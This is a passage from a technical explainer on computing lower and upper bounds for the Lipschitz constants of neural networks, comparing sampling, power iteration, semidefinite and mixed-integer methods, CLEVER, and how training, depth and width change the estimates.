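One can also find $v$ by gradient ascent on $\|Jv\|$. *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (2022) shows that this method is closely related to power iteration and finds no theoretical reason to prefer gradient ascent. In the example above, gradient ascent with a step size of 1 gives 6.59 in the second round, slightly less than the 6.67 from power iteration.

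The number of rounds needed depends on the network. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* compared three rounds of a matrix-free method with three rounds on an explicit Jacobian and got almost identical results. That supports the matrix-free products, but it doesn't show that three rounds are enough, because both calculations stopped after three. It is safer to continue until the estimate stops rising. For a large set of inputs, one can run a few rounds on all of them and then many more on the hundred with the highest estimates.

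### Which inputs to use

Training data are the usual starting point, because they represent the inputs the network has to handle. Concentrating on misclassified images seems to offer little advantage, at least for the residual network that Khromov and Singh trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Misclassified images had high Jacobian norms more often, but the maximum was similar for correctly classified images, and the correlation between an image's loss and its Jacobian norm was only 0.03.

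Computing a lower bound at random points requires no dataset. Jordan and Dimakis drew 1,000 random points per domain for small networks, and the resulting bounds were on average a third or more below the exact constant. Random points from the whole space of possible images look like television static. The network's Jacobians at these points still give valid lower bounds for that space, but they may have little to do with how the network responds to photographs.

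Convex combinations, such as 30% of one image plus 70% of another, fill the space between data points and often cross from one class to another. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 training images with the highest norms and averaged them in pairs. The distribution of norms moved upwards, but by less than a factor of two.

They also tried adversarial inputs on six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, moving each image by a distance of up to 0.5 in 1,000 steps. The largest Jacobian norm rose for three networks and fell for the other three, by at most 6% in each case. This is not very surprising, because the attack is designed to increase the loss, not the Jacobian norm. Adding random noise to the inputs of a different set of networks didn't change their bounds much either.

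The original inputs should stay in the set alongside any extra ones, so that the maximum cannot decrease. But if the claim is about natural photographs, mixtures and noisy images may lie outside the domain.

Some methods extrapolate from the sample instead of keeping its maximum. CLEVER, for instance, fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest norms from many batches. The resulting estimate can exceed the true constant, so it is no longer a lower bound. Jordan and Dimakis found it 37% too low on average for handwritten digits but 28% too high for synthetic data.

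### Searching for steeper inputs

Instead of taking inputs as they come, one can search for an input with a high norm. The obvious method is gradient ascent: compute how the norm changes with the input and move uphill. For a ReLU network this fails, as Scaman and Virmaux note, because the norm is piecewise constant. In the one-input network from the first section, the slope is 0.5 everywhere between 0 and 4. At $x=2$ the derivative of the slope is exactly zero, so gradient ascent never moves and never finds the steep stretch that starts at 4. (Gradient ascent on the direction $v$ works, since $\|Jv\|$ does vary with $v$ while the input stays fixed.)

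Gradient ascent can work directly on networks with smooth activation functions, because their Jacobians change gradually. For a ReLU network, one could replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, then evaluate the original network at the resulting input. The lower bound is still valid because it doesn't depend on how the input was found.

Simulated annealing needs no gradient, but in the 2018 experiments on networks with two inputs, it often gave a lower bound smaller than the largest Jacobian norm at the data points. Starting the search at the data point with the largest Jacobian norm and keeping the largest value found guarantees a bound at least as high as the one from the data.

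Grid search covers the domain evenly, but Scaman and Virmaux consider it practical only for about five inputs or fewer. With 20 grid points per input, it needs 400 evaluations for two inputs, 3.2 million for five, and about $10^{1020}$ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

### Pairs of inputs instead of Jacobians

The definition of the Lipschitz constant suggests another lower bound, which needs no derivatives. For any two inputs in the domain, the difference quotient

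$$\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}$$

is at most $L$, so the largest quotient over all pairs in a dataset is also a lower bound.

Khromov and Singh compared the two methods at eight points during the training of a small network. The largest quotient was always between 45% and 74% of the largest Jacobian norm. At the last point, after 50,000 passes through the training data, the largest quotient was 8.84 and the largest norm was 19.39. A quotient averages the slope along the line between two inputs. Inputs in a real dataset are usually far apart, so a short steep stretch of that line has little effect on the average.

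The quotient can also give a larger lower bound than the Jacobians. In the one-input network, the inputs 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 all lie outside the steep stretch, and the largest slope at any of them is 1. But the output rises from 1.5 at $x=3$ to 8 at $x=7$, which gives a quotient of 1.625. Some point between 3 and 7 must therefore have a slope of at least 1.625, and computing Jacobians at a few points in that interval would probably find the true maximum of 4. So it may be worth sampling between the pairs with the highest quotients.

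Quotients can also give gradient ascent a nonzero gradient to follow. Between $x=2$ and $y=4.5$, the quotient is 1.2, and it increases if either point moves to the right. Moving both points to the right leads to $x=4$ and $y=5$, where the quotient is 4. Gradient ascent would still get stuck if both points started below 4.

Comparing all pairs requires only one forward pass per input, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. The small network's 4,000 training examples form 8 million pairs, while ImageNet would form about 720 billion.

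### What it costs

Using every ImageNet training image means evaluating about 1.2 million Jacobians, each 1,000 by 150,528. Khromov and Singh estimate that doing this for a single checkpoint takes about as much compute as an entire training run. They used samples of 200,000 images for a residual network and 50,000 for a vision transformer.

Computing the lower bound can take more or less computation than training, depending on the method. Training for 90 epochs takes about 108 million passes through the network, counting a forward and backward pass on one image as a single pass. Building every Jacobian row by row would take 1.2 billion backward passes, about eleven times as many. Twenty rounds of power iteration need 40 products per image, or 48 million in total, less than half the number for training. These counts are rough because the different kinds of pass take different amounts of computation.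 Khromov and Singh also applied power iteration to Jacobians they had already built, which in some cases was almost ten times faster than PyTorch's norm function.

To see what sampling loses, they computed the norms for the whole ImageNet training set on a smaller residual network and then drew 1,000 random subsets of each size:

| Images in subset | Average lower bound | Shortfall from the full training set |
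|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 | 20.9% |
| 100,000 | 235.0 | 15.7% |
| 200,000 | 249.3 | 10.5% |
| 300,000 | 257.0 | 7.8% |
| 400,000 | 262.2 | 5.9% |

The shortfall is relative to the maximum on the training set, not to the true Lipschitz constant, which could be much higher. Results also varied between subsets of 200,000 images, with a standard deviation of 21. A difference of 10% between two models could therefore come entirely from the choice of images, so both models should be evaluated on the same ones. Evaluating each model at the other's best input also helps.

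### Errors and how they show

You can check whether the network was left in training mode by computing the norm for the same image twice, once alone and once in a batch with other images. If the results differ by more than rounding error, dropout or batch normalization is probably still in training mode. Training mode can also alter the model, because batch normalization then normally updates its stored averages on every forward pass.

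Automatic differentiation can return a wrong Jacobian where the input to a ReLU is exactly zero. In an example from Jordan and Dimakis, PyTorch gives the identity function a slope of 2. This can happen in practice because real networks and images contain many exact zeros. If a network has no biases, for example, a completely black patch of an image gives an input of zero to the ReLU of every first-layer neuron connected only to that patch. One check is to add a tiny amount of random noise to the input that gave the largest norm and recompute the norm there. A sudden drop suggests that the original value was an artefact. A difference quotient over a short step in the direction $v$ is an independent test, and for the identity function it gives the correct slope of 1.

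Saturated softmax outputs produce bounds that are valid but nearly useless. With two classes whose logits differ by 20, the softmax shrinks any small change in the logits by a factor of at least 240 million. Trained networks are often this confident on their training data. Khromov and Singh found that adding a softmax to a trained network greatly reduced the lower bound. The typical sign is that most norms are close to zero and the few large ones belong to images the classifier is unsure about. Computing the bound for the logits avoids the problem. Anyone who needs a bound for the probabilities should include inputs near the decision boundary.

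Low numerical precision can make the result too large or too small. Half-precision numbers near 10 are about 0.008 apart, and the largest is 65,504. The length of $J^\top Jv$ can reach the square of the spectral norm, so it can overflow once the norm exceeds 256. Overflow produces infinite or undefined values, but one can detect ordinary rounding error only by repeating the calculation in higher precision. It is usually enough to search in single precision and recompute the largest value in double precision. Difference quotients are more sensitive to rounding. Single-precision numbers near 10 are about a millionth apart, so if a step changes the logits by only a few millionths, the quotient is mostly rounding error.

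One can check whether the sample is large enough by plotting the highest norm found so far against the number of inputs. If the curve is still rising at the end, the sample is too small. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the sample is large enough, because the inputs may all have missed a narrow region where the network is steep.

### A short recipe

In the pseudocode below, `J(x)` stands for the Jacobian at `x`, which the program never builds.

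```
f = network in evaluation mode, returning logits
best = 0

for each x in inputs:
    v = random vector shaped like x, scaled to length 1
    previous = 0
    repeat at most 100 times:
        u = J(x) v                    # Jacobian-vector product
        s = length(u)
        if s > best:
            best, best_x, best_v = s, x, v
        if s <= 1.0001 * previous:
            leave the inner loop
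        previous = s
        w = transpose(J(x)) u         # vector-Jacobian product
        v = w / length(w)

recompute length(J(best_x) best_v) in double precision
for a few small steps h:
    compare it with length(f(best_x + h best_v) - f(best_x)) / h
```

For a ReLU network, the values in the last comparison should agree almost exactly if the step stays inside one linear region. If no reasonable `h` makes them agree, something is wrong with the Jacobian.

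The record should state the output, norms, domain, preprocessing, numerical precision and exact version of the weights. It should also state how many inputs were used, how they were chosen, and how many rounds of power iteration each one got. The median and the ten highest norms are also useful, because they show whether a single image gave a norm far above the rest. The record should include the preprocessed input that gave the maximum and its direction $v$, so that anyone with the same weights can check the bound with one Jacobian-vector product instead of repeating the search.

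## How to check the lower bound against the true value

Suppose the steepest region of a network fills one thousandth of the domain. If you draw 1,000 inputs uniformly at random, the probability that all of them miss it is $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. You need about 3,000 draws to reduce that probability to 5%. After 1,000 draws, you can be 95% confident that the norm exceeds the largest one you found on less than 0.3% of the domain, but you have no upper limit on the norm there.

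With many inputs, a region can be wide and still have almost no volume. In the space of 784-pixel images, a box that covers 99% of the range of every pixel fills 0.04% of the volume. A box that covers half of every range fills about $10^{-236}$ of it.

Drawing more random inputs rarely shows whether the lower bound is close to the true Lipschitz constant. A better check is an upper bound close to the sampled value, because the true constant must lie between the two. Without such a bound, one can only search for inputs where the network's output changes faster and see whether the maximum rises.

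### Looking for steeper inputs near the data

Khromov and Singh tested the sampled lower bound in several settings, of which the easiest to interpret is a toy problem with two inputs. They drew 15 points from each of three overlapping Gaussian distributions and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons until it classified all 45 points correctly. The largest Jacobian norm on the training points was 135.8. A search over a million points in the square from −5 to 5 gave 144.2, and the product bound was 389.1. The sampled bound was therefore only 6% below the value from the search, while the product bound was 2.7 times that value.

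This test may be easier to pass than it looks. Khromov and Singh describe their fully connected networks as having no biases. In such a network, multiplying an input by a positive number leaves every gate unchanged, so the Jacobian is the same along any ray from the origin. If the toy network has this form, the Jacobian at each of the million points depends only on the point's direction from the origin, and the 45 training points already cover those directions at average intervals of 8 degrees. This would also explain why extending the search to the square from −10 to 10 gave exactly the same maximum.

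A second test used networks with 40 inputs, trained on 4,000 examples from MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals. Khromov and Singh added the 1,000 test examples and a million random mixtures of two examples, each giving one example a weight between 10% and 50%. The maximum over this larger set was far closer to the original lower bound than to the product bound.

For ResNet50, a residual network with 50 layers trained on ImageNet, the sampled lower bound and the product bound are about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The product bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training. A gap this large can arise without a dramatic error in any one layer, because overestimating by a factor of 6.3 in each of 50 layers gives a total factor of about $10^{40}$.

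To check whether the lower bound was far below the true value, Khromov and Singh used the averaged pairs of steep images from the previous section, which raised the norms of the smaller ResNet18 by less than a factor of 2. But that factor compares the distribution for the averaged images with the distribution for all training images, so it doesn't show whether the maximum rose or whether the averaged images were steeper than the images they came from.

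Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound is much more faithful than the product bound to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, which is the constant over the region in and around the data. The evidence for that region is fairly good, since mixtures, noisy inputs and adversarial inputs did not raise the maximum by much. But all of these inputs are close to the data or between data points, so the tests provide little evidence about the constant over all inputs. In the 2018 experiments on handwritten digits, simulated annealing was not restricted to the data and found a norm 2.8 times the largest one on the dataset.

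The gap between the two bounds for ResNet50 doesn't show how close the lower bound is to the true value either. It shows only that at least one of the bounds is useless as an estimate. Even if the lower bound were too low by a factor of 1,000, the gap would still be about 40 orders of magnitude, and the product bound would account for almost all of it.

### A pruned network with tight bounds on both sides

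The best evidence for a sampled bound over all inputs comes from a pruned network. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, trained a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons on handwritten digits. They set the smallest 95% of its weights to zero and kept training the rest, which preserved the test accuracy. They considered only the output for the digit 8 and measured a change in the image by the largest change in any pixel (the infinity norm).

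| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest gradient norm at 50,000 random points around zero | 84.2 |
| LiPopt, degree 4 (upper bound) | 88.3 |
| LiPopt, degree 3 (upper bound) | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite relaxation (upper bound) | 98.8 |
| Product bound | 691.5 |

The upper bounds hold for every possible input, so the true constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3, and the sampled value is at most 5% too low. The product bound is about eight times too high. This result is much stronger than the tests on ResNets, but it covers only one small network with a single output. Latorre and colleagues give no figures for the dense version of the network, so it is unclear whether pruning made the sampling more accurate.

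LiPopt, their method, starts like SeqLip by letting each gate take any value between 0 and 1. The slope is then a polynomial in the gates and the direction of the input change. To prove that a polynomial $p$ never exceeds some number $\lambda$, LiPopt tries to write $\lambda-p$ as a sum of terms that cannot be negative. For the one-input network from the first section, $p=0.5\,\sigma_1+3.5\,\sigma_2-3\,\sigma_3$, and

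$$4-p=0.5\,(1-\sigma_1)+3.5\,(1-\sigma_2)+3\,\sigma_3 .$$

Every term on the right is at least 0 when the gates are between 0 and 1, so the slope never exceeds 4. For deeper networks, the terms are products of several factors, each $\sigma_i$ or $1-\sigma_i$. A linear program (an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) finds the weights of these products that give the smallest $\lambda$. Allowing products of higher degree can tighten the bound, as the table shows for degrees 3 and 4.

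The difficulty is the number of products. For a handwritten-digit network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million products of degree up to 2 and 930 million of degree up to 3. They pruned the network because, once most connections are removed, many gates never interact and LiPopt can leave out their products.

Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, discuss a much cheaper way to improve on the product bound, due to Combettes and Pesquet. Write each diagonal matrix of gates as $D=\tfrac12(I+Z)$, where the entries of $Z$ lie between −1 and 1. With one hidden layer, the Jacobian becomes $\tfrac12(W_2W_1+W_2ZW_1)$, so

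$$L\le\tfrac12\big(\|W_2W_1\|+\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\big).$$

In the one-input network, $W_2W_1=0.5+3.5-3=1$ and the product bound is about 8.0. The new bound is therefore about 4.5, and the true constant is 4. The new bound never exceeds the product bound. The number of terms doubles with every hidden layer, but nine hidden layers need only 512.

### Exact computation in a neighbourhood

None of these upper bounds uses the biases, so they allow combinations of gates that no input produces. Jordan and Dimakis avoid this by describing the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each gate is a variable equal to 0 or 1, and linear inequalities containing the weights and biases force that variable to be 1 exactly when its neuron is on. More inequalities describe the backward pass that computes the gradient, and the program maximizes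 the gradient's norm.

In the one-input network, the inputs within distance 1 of $x=3.5$ lie between 2.5 and 4.5. In this range the first gate is always open and the third is always closed, so only the second can vary. The slope is 0.5 or 4 depending on the second gate, and both slopes occur, so the local constant is 4. Over the whole domain from 0 to 10, the second and third gates can both vary, which gives four combinations. The combination with the second gate closed and the third open is impossible, because $x$ would have to be both below 4 and above 5.

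With more neurons, the solver rules out groups of gate combinations instead of trying each one. It first lets the undecided gates take fractional values, which gives an upper bound. Then it picks a gate and solves the problem once with the gate open and once with it closed. If the upper bound for one of these cases is below the largest slope found so far, the solver can discard that case. If you stop it early, the highest remaining upper bound is still a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

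In the worst case, each additional undecided gate doubles the work. The work therefore depends on the size of the neighbourhood as well as the size of the network, since most gates may be fixed if the inputs can vary only slightly. The method is also easier to use with norms that a linear program can express, such as the sum of absolute values, than with the Euclidean norm.

### Bound propagation

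Calculating the range of every quantity in the network, layer by layer, gives a local upper bound with less computation. For inputs between 6 and 10 in the example, all three ReLUs receive positive numbers, so all gates are open and the slope must be 1, a quarter of the global constant. If a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, its gate can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The backward pass then combines the ranges of the gates with the weights to produce a range for each entry of the Jacobian.

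Plain ranges become too wide after a few layers because they don't capture how quantities depend on one another. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, subtracting the range of $x$ from itself gives −1 to 1, although $x-x$ is always 0. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses linear functions as bounds instead of plain numbers, so that such terms can cancel. The method bounds both the forward and backward passes this way, and it can split undecided cases to tighten the result. Shi, Wang and colleagues report bounds comparable to the exact values on tiny models, and the method also handled much larger models for which exact computation was impossible.

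Restricting the inputs to a neighbourhood can change the bound considerably. Latorre and colleagues used ranges of this kind to narrow the possible values of the gates in LiPopt, and on 15 random networks the average local bounds were clearly below the global ones. But a local bound can only be used to check a lower bound sampled from the same neighbourhood. A lower bound sampled from the whole dataset may exceed it, which looks contradictory even though both values are correct.

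### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP uses a semidefinite program to bound the Euclidean Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A semidefinite program minimizes a linear function under the condition that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Magron and Wang give the general theory in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022).

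Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$, and let $\Delta y$ be the difference between the outputs. For ReLU number $i$, let $\Delta z_i$ be the difference in what it receives and $\Delta a_i$ the difference in what it passes on. The slope of a ReLU is between 0 and 1, so $\Delta a_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta z_i$, and the product $\Delta a_i(\Delta z_i-\Delta a_i)$ cannot be negative. LipSDP looks for nonnegative numbers $\lambda_i$ such that

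$$L^2\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta y\|^2\ \ge\ \sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta a_i(\Delta z_i-\Delta a_i)$$

for all values of $\Delta x$ and the $\Delta a_i$. Since the right side is at least 0, this proves that $\|\Delta y\|\le L\|\Delta x\|$. The left side minus the right side is a quadratic expression, which is never negative if and only if its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The program finds the $\lambda_i$ that allow the smallest $L$.

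For the network $r(x)+r(-x)$, which equals $|x|$, choose $L=1$ and set both $\lambda_i$ to 2. The left side minus the right side simplifies to

$$(\Delta x-\Delta a_1+\Delta a_2)^2 ,$$

which is never negative, so LipSDP finds the true constant of 1. For $r(x)-r(-x)$, which equals $x$, the smallest bound it can prove is 2. The condition on each ReLU doesn't exclude the possibility that both gates are open, which is the same weakness that SeqLip has.

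LipSDP comes in several versions, and the most elaborate one, LipSDP-Network, is not a valid upper bound. It also assumes that

$$(\Delta a_i-\Delta a_j)(\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j-\Delta a_i+\Delta a_j)\ge0$$

for pairs of neurons. If the inputs to both neurons rise by 1 while one gate is open and the other closed, the left side is −1. Pauli and colleagues reported this error in 2021. The version with a separate $\lambda_i$ for each neuron, described above, is sound.

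Latorre and colleagues mention another limitation. LipSDP bounds the Euclidean constant, and converting that bound to the infinity norm multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs. For handwritten digits that is a factor of 28, so they left LipSDP out of the comparison on the pruned network.

The matrix in LipSDP covers all the neurons, so the computation needed to solve the program grows quickly with the size of the network. ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, uses the fact that each layer interacts only with the layers next to it. It eliminates one layer at a time and passes a smaller matrix to the next, so it solves a series of small problems instead of one large one. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small problem with a formula. Because both variants set the $\lambda_i$ of one layer before they reach the next, the bound can be looser than that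 of LipSDP.

This approach still reaches only modest network sizes. In *Beyond Lipschitz*, Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026) ran ECLipsE on ReLU networks with 3, 5 or 20 layers and 50, 100 or 200 neurons per layer, trained to predict house prices. For comparison, they computed the largest difference quotient over pairs of data points. This took less than 9 seconds for every network, while ECLipsE was slower on five of them and took up to 96 seconds. The two values were nearly the same in the cases they plotted.

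However, on four of the nine networks, the value from ECLipsE was below the largest difference quotient, which is impossible if both bounds are valid. Dölz and colleagues say that ECLipsE underestimated the constant and that it relied on its fast variant for all of these networks. The cause might be a numerical problem, or the two programs may have scaled the inputs or outputs differently. Comparing an upper bound with a sampled lower bound can reveal such problems, so it is worth doing even if you only need the upper bound.

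### Networks with a known constant

One can also test a method on a network whose Lipschitz constant is known. The simplest case is a single linear layer. Dölz and colleagues trained such a layer on the house prices 100 times from different starting weights. In every run, the largest difference quotient in the data was within 0.0112 of the exact constant, which was about 1.12. But a linear function has the same Jacobian everywhere, so this tests only whether some pair of data points differs in nearly the direction that the layer stretches most.

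Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, constructed deep ReLU networks with a known Lipschitz constant. They start with random weight matrices and align the direction that each layer stretches most with the direction that the next layer stretches most. They also ensure that the vectors passing between layers in this direction have no negative entries, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. An input in the direction that the first layer stretches most is then stretched by the full spectral norm of every layer. The product bound is therefore exact, and the Lipschitz constant is 1 if every spectral norm is 1.

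A tiny example has weight matrices

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0.8&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

both with a spectral norm of 1. The input $(1,0)$ becomes $(0.6,0.8)$, passes through the ReLUs unchanged, and gives an output of $0.36+0.64=1$.

Piat and colleagues built networks of different depths and widths and ran LipSDP-Network, two versions of SeqLip and a random search for large difference quotients on them. The number of inputs always equalled the width of the layers. The random search became less accurate as the number of inputs increased, unless the number of samples increased too. Depth made no visible difference to its accuracy. LipSDP-Network was very accurate for small networks but could not solve the larger ones. SeqLip's accuracy depended heavily on how it searched for the best gates. A genetic algorithm found values close to 1, but the greedy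 search rarely did.

These comparisons come from single runs, and the networks are unusual. Piat and colleagues warn that the constant is easy to find for this kind of network, because only the steepest direction of the first matrix is needed. The product bound would also be exact here, so its main weakness would not show. Good results on these networks are therefore only weak evidence that a method is accurate, though bad results are a serious warning.

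They are still useful for testing code. If you evaluate the Jacobian at the known steepest input, a program for the lower bound should return 1, apart from rounding error. A smaller value probably means power iteration stopped too early, and a larger one means the program isn't computing a lower bound.

### Extrapolating with CLEVER

CLEVER uses sampled gradient norms to estimate the maximum without having to find it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to estimate how far an attacker must move an input to change the prediction. It works on the difference between the predicted class's logit and another class's logit. Around a given input, it draws many batches of random points, computes the norm of this difference's gradient at each point, and keeps the largest norm from each batch. Then it fits the distribution

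$$G(y)=\exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{a-y}{b}\Big)^{c}\right)\quad\text{for }y<a$$

to these batch maxima. This is the reverse Weibull distribution, which never produces values above $a$, so the fitted $a$ is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the difference between the two logits by $a$ gives an estimate of the distance.

The choice of the reverse Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maxima of large samples settle into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape must belong to one of three families of distributions, and only the reverse Weibull has an upper limit. But the gradient norm of a ReLU network takes only finitely many values. In the one-input network, the maximum of ten random slopes is 4 in about 65% of batches and 1 in nearly all the others, so there is no smooth tail to extrapolate. Large networks have so many regions that the maxima can look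 continuous, but the theory still doesn't guarantee that the fitted limit is right. Jordan and Dimakis found that CLEVER's estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low (see the previous section).

Ian Goodfellow criticized CLEVER in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). He argued that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, and that CLEVER can fail under gradient masking, where a network's gradients are small or uninformative even though its output can change a great deal. Suppose a network first rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. Its output then changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would estimate a Lipschitz constant of zero and rate the network as extremely robust, but an attacker could still change the output by pushing pixels past the rounding thresholds.

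*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a reply from the CLEVER team, keeps the rounding in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, so that the gradients again reflect how the output responds to the input. The paper demonstrates this on a 121-layer image classifier. One can also object that a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theory behind CLEVER never covered it.

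Neither answer is enough, because the smooth approximation works only if someone already knows which operation masks the gradients, and masking doesn't require real jumps. Replacing each jump of height 1 with a ramp 0.001 wide gives the function a Lipschitz constant of 1,000. If the ramps are one unit apart, 1,000 random points between two thresholds all miss the ramp with probability 0.37. The batch maxima would often all be zero, which gives no basis for extrapolating to 1,000.

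### Choosing a check

The limits in this table are approximate, because running times also depend on the norm, the sparsity and the number of undecided gates.

| Network | Check |
|---|---|
| Two or three inputs | A grid, refined until the largest norm stops rising |
| Up to a few dozen undecided gates | Exact computation with a mixed-integer program |
| A few layers with up to a few hundred neurons each | LiPopt if the network is sparse, otherwise LipSDP or ECLipsE |
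| Larger networks, in a small neighbourhood of one input | Bound propagation |
| ImageNet classifiers and other very large networks | A search from the steepest known inputs, with the result reported only as a lower bound |

For all but the smallest and largest networks in the table, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound shows whether the check succeeded. With a ratio of 1.05, as for the pruned network, it hardly matters which bound you use. With a ratio of 10, a twofold difference between two models' lower bounds doesn't show which model has the larger constant. To show that model A has a larger constant than model B, you need a lower bound for A that exceeds an upper bound for B, over the same domain and in the same norms.

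## Why estimates differ by orders of magnitude between models

Two Lipschitz estimates can differ by a factor of a million because one network is steeper, because the estimates use different units, or because one bound is much looser than the other. A steeper network usually has a higher sampled lower bound and a higher product bound, though the two rarely increase by the same factor. Changing the scale of the inputs or outputs multiplies both bounds by the same factor. A loose method raises only the upper bound, and a poor choice of inputs reduces only the lower bound.

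### How gains multiply over layers

Suppose each layer of a network stretches vectors in one direction by a factor of 1.5, and the result lies in the direction that the next layer stretches by 1.5. Ten layers then stretch the input by a factor of 58, and fifty by about 640 million. If each layer multiplies the length by 0.8 instead, fifty layers reduce it to about 0.000014 of the original. A modest difference per layer can therefore make the true constants of two deep networks differ by many orders of magnitude.

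Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, estimate this gain for networks with random initial weights. For $M$ layers, $n$ inputs, $m$ outputs and $d$ neurons per hidden layer, their formula is

$$L\approx\frac{2\sqrt d}{\sqrt{(d+n)(d+m)}}\,(\sqrt n+\sqrt m)\,\alpha^M q^{M-1},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the initial weights and $q$ depends on the activation function. Each extra layer multiplies the estimate by $\alpha q$. For ReLU, they set $q^2$ to 1/4, the variance of a gate that is open half the time. But the calculation needs the average of the squared gate, which is 1/2, so the factor per layer should be $\alpha/\sqrt2$ instead of $\alpha/2$. Their depth experiment used $\alpha=2$ and showed exponential growth. The corrected factor of 1.41 predicts this, but the original factor of 1 does not.

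With $\alpha=1$, the corrected factor is 0.71, so adding layers to an untrained network makes it less sensitive. Khromov and Singh found the same effect in small fully connected networks with up to five hidden layers. According to their fitted trends, doubling the depth divides the sampled lower bound by about 5.7 in untrained networks but multiplies it by about 4.1 in trained ones. The product bound rises in both cases, by a factor of about 1.2 before training and 10 after. For untrained networks, whether sensitivity appears to increase with depth therefore depends on which bound is used.

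The effect of depth was much weaker in the networks that Abuduweili and Liu trained on handwritten digits. With 128 neurons per hidden layer, the estimated constant was 76.0 for two layers and 102.5 for four. The initial weights mattered more. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 in the four-layer network increased the estimate after training from 102.5 to 819.6, while accuracy rose from 96.5% to 97.4%. So the estimates for two networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy can differ by a factor of eight because of a setting that few people would report.

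### Training and the size of the logits

Classifiers are usually trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, if the logit of the correct class is higher by $m$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. It is 0.0067 for $m=5$ and 0.000045 for $m=10$, but never zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can reduce the loss further by scaling up all the logits. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles the logits, the Jacobian and both bounds without changing any predictions.

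Khromov and Singh tracked the bounds while training networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals. The table shows how much the bounds grew from initialization to the end of training, averaged over four runs.

| Hidden neurons | Growth of sampled lower bound | Growth of product bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 times | 66 times |
| 65,536 | 40 times | 10 times |

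The description of the two bounds as starting close together and then rapidly drifting apart fits their difference but not their ratio. The ratio hardly changed for the narrower network and shrank by a factor of four for the wider one.

The lower bound also depends on how long the network has been trained. In one run of the narrower network, it was 0.37 before training, 1.34 after 1,000 passes through the data, 7.97 after 5,000 and 19.39 after 50,000. Two networks with the same architecture and data can therefore have bounds that differ more than tenfold if one is measured early in training and the other at the end.

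The cross-entropy loss can't fully explain this growth, because Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with a squared-error loss, which penalizes outputs that overshoot their targets. Fitting the data also requires a steeper function than the nearly flat one a small network starts with.

For ResNet50, a large image classifier, the fitted trends imply that the lower bound rose by about 22% over the last 30 of 90 training epochs, while the product bound rose roughly 19-fold. Most of this growth in the product bound is probably a poor indication of how the function changed near the training images.

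Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits the growth. In the four-layer digit classifier of Abuduweili and Liu, the strongest penalty they tried reduced the estimate from 102.6 to 40.1, and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 94.0%.

### Width and label noise

Making a network wider can increase or reduce its Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of 16 widths on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs, grouped here into 20 classes. The sampled lower bound, the product bound and the average Jacobian norm all rose with width, peaked near the interpolation threshold, and then fell. At this threshold, a network has just enough parameters to fit all its training data. Khromov and Singh put it at about 50,000 parameters for this dataset, one per training image. The error on new images also peaked there, a pattern known as double descent.

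The usual explanation is that a network at the interpolation threshold can fit the data in very few ways, so its function has to bend sharply to pass through every point. A wider network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one.

This also helps interpret the claim by Abuduweili and Liu that wider networks have smaller constants. In their two-layer digit classifiers, the estimate fell from 76.0 to 68.9 as the width rose from 128 to 512. But even the narrowest network has about 100,000 weights for 60,000 training images, so all of them are probably beyond the peak. Their result doesn't show what happens to networks too small to fit their data.

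Wrong labels make the data harder to fit smoothly. Suppose two nearly identical images are 0.1 apart. If they have the same label, the network can give both the same output. If one is mislabeled and the network has to output 1 for one image and −1 for the other, its Lipschitz constant must be at least $2/0.1=20$.

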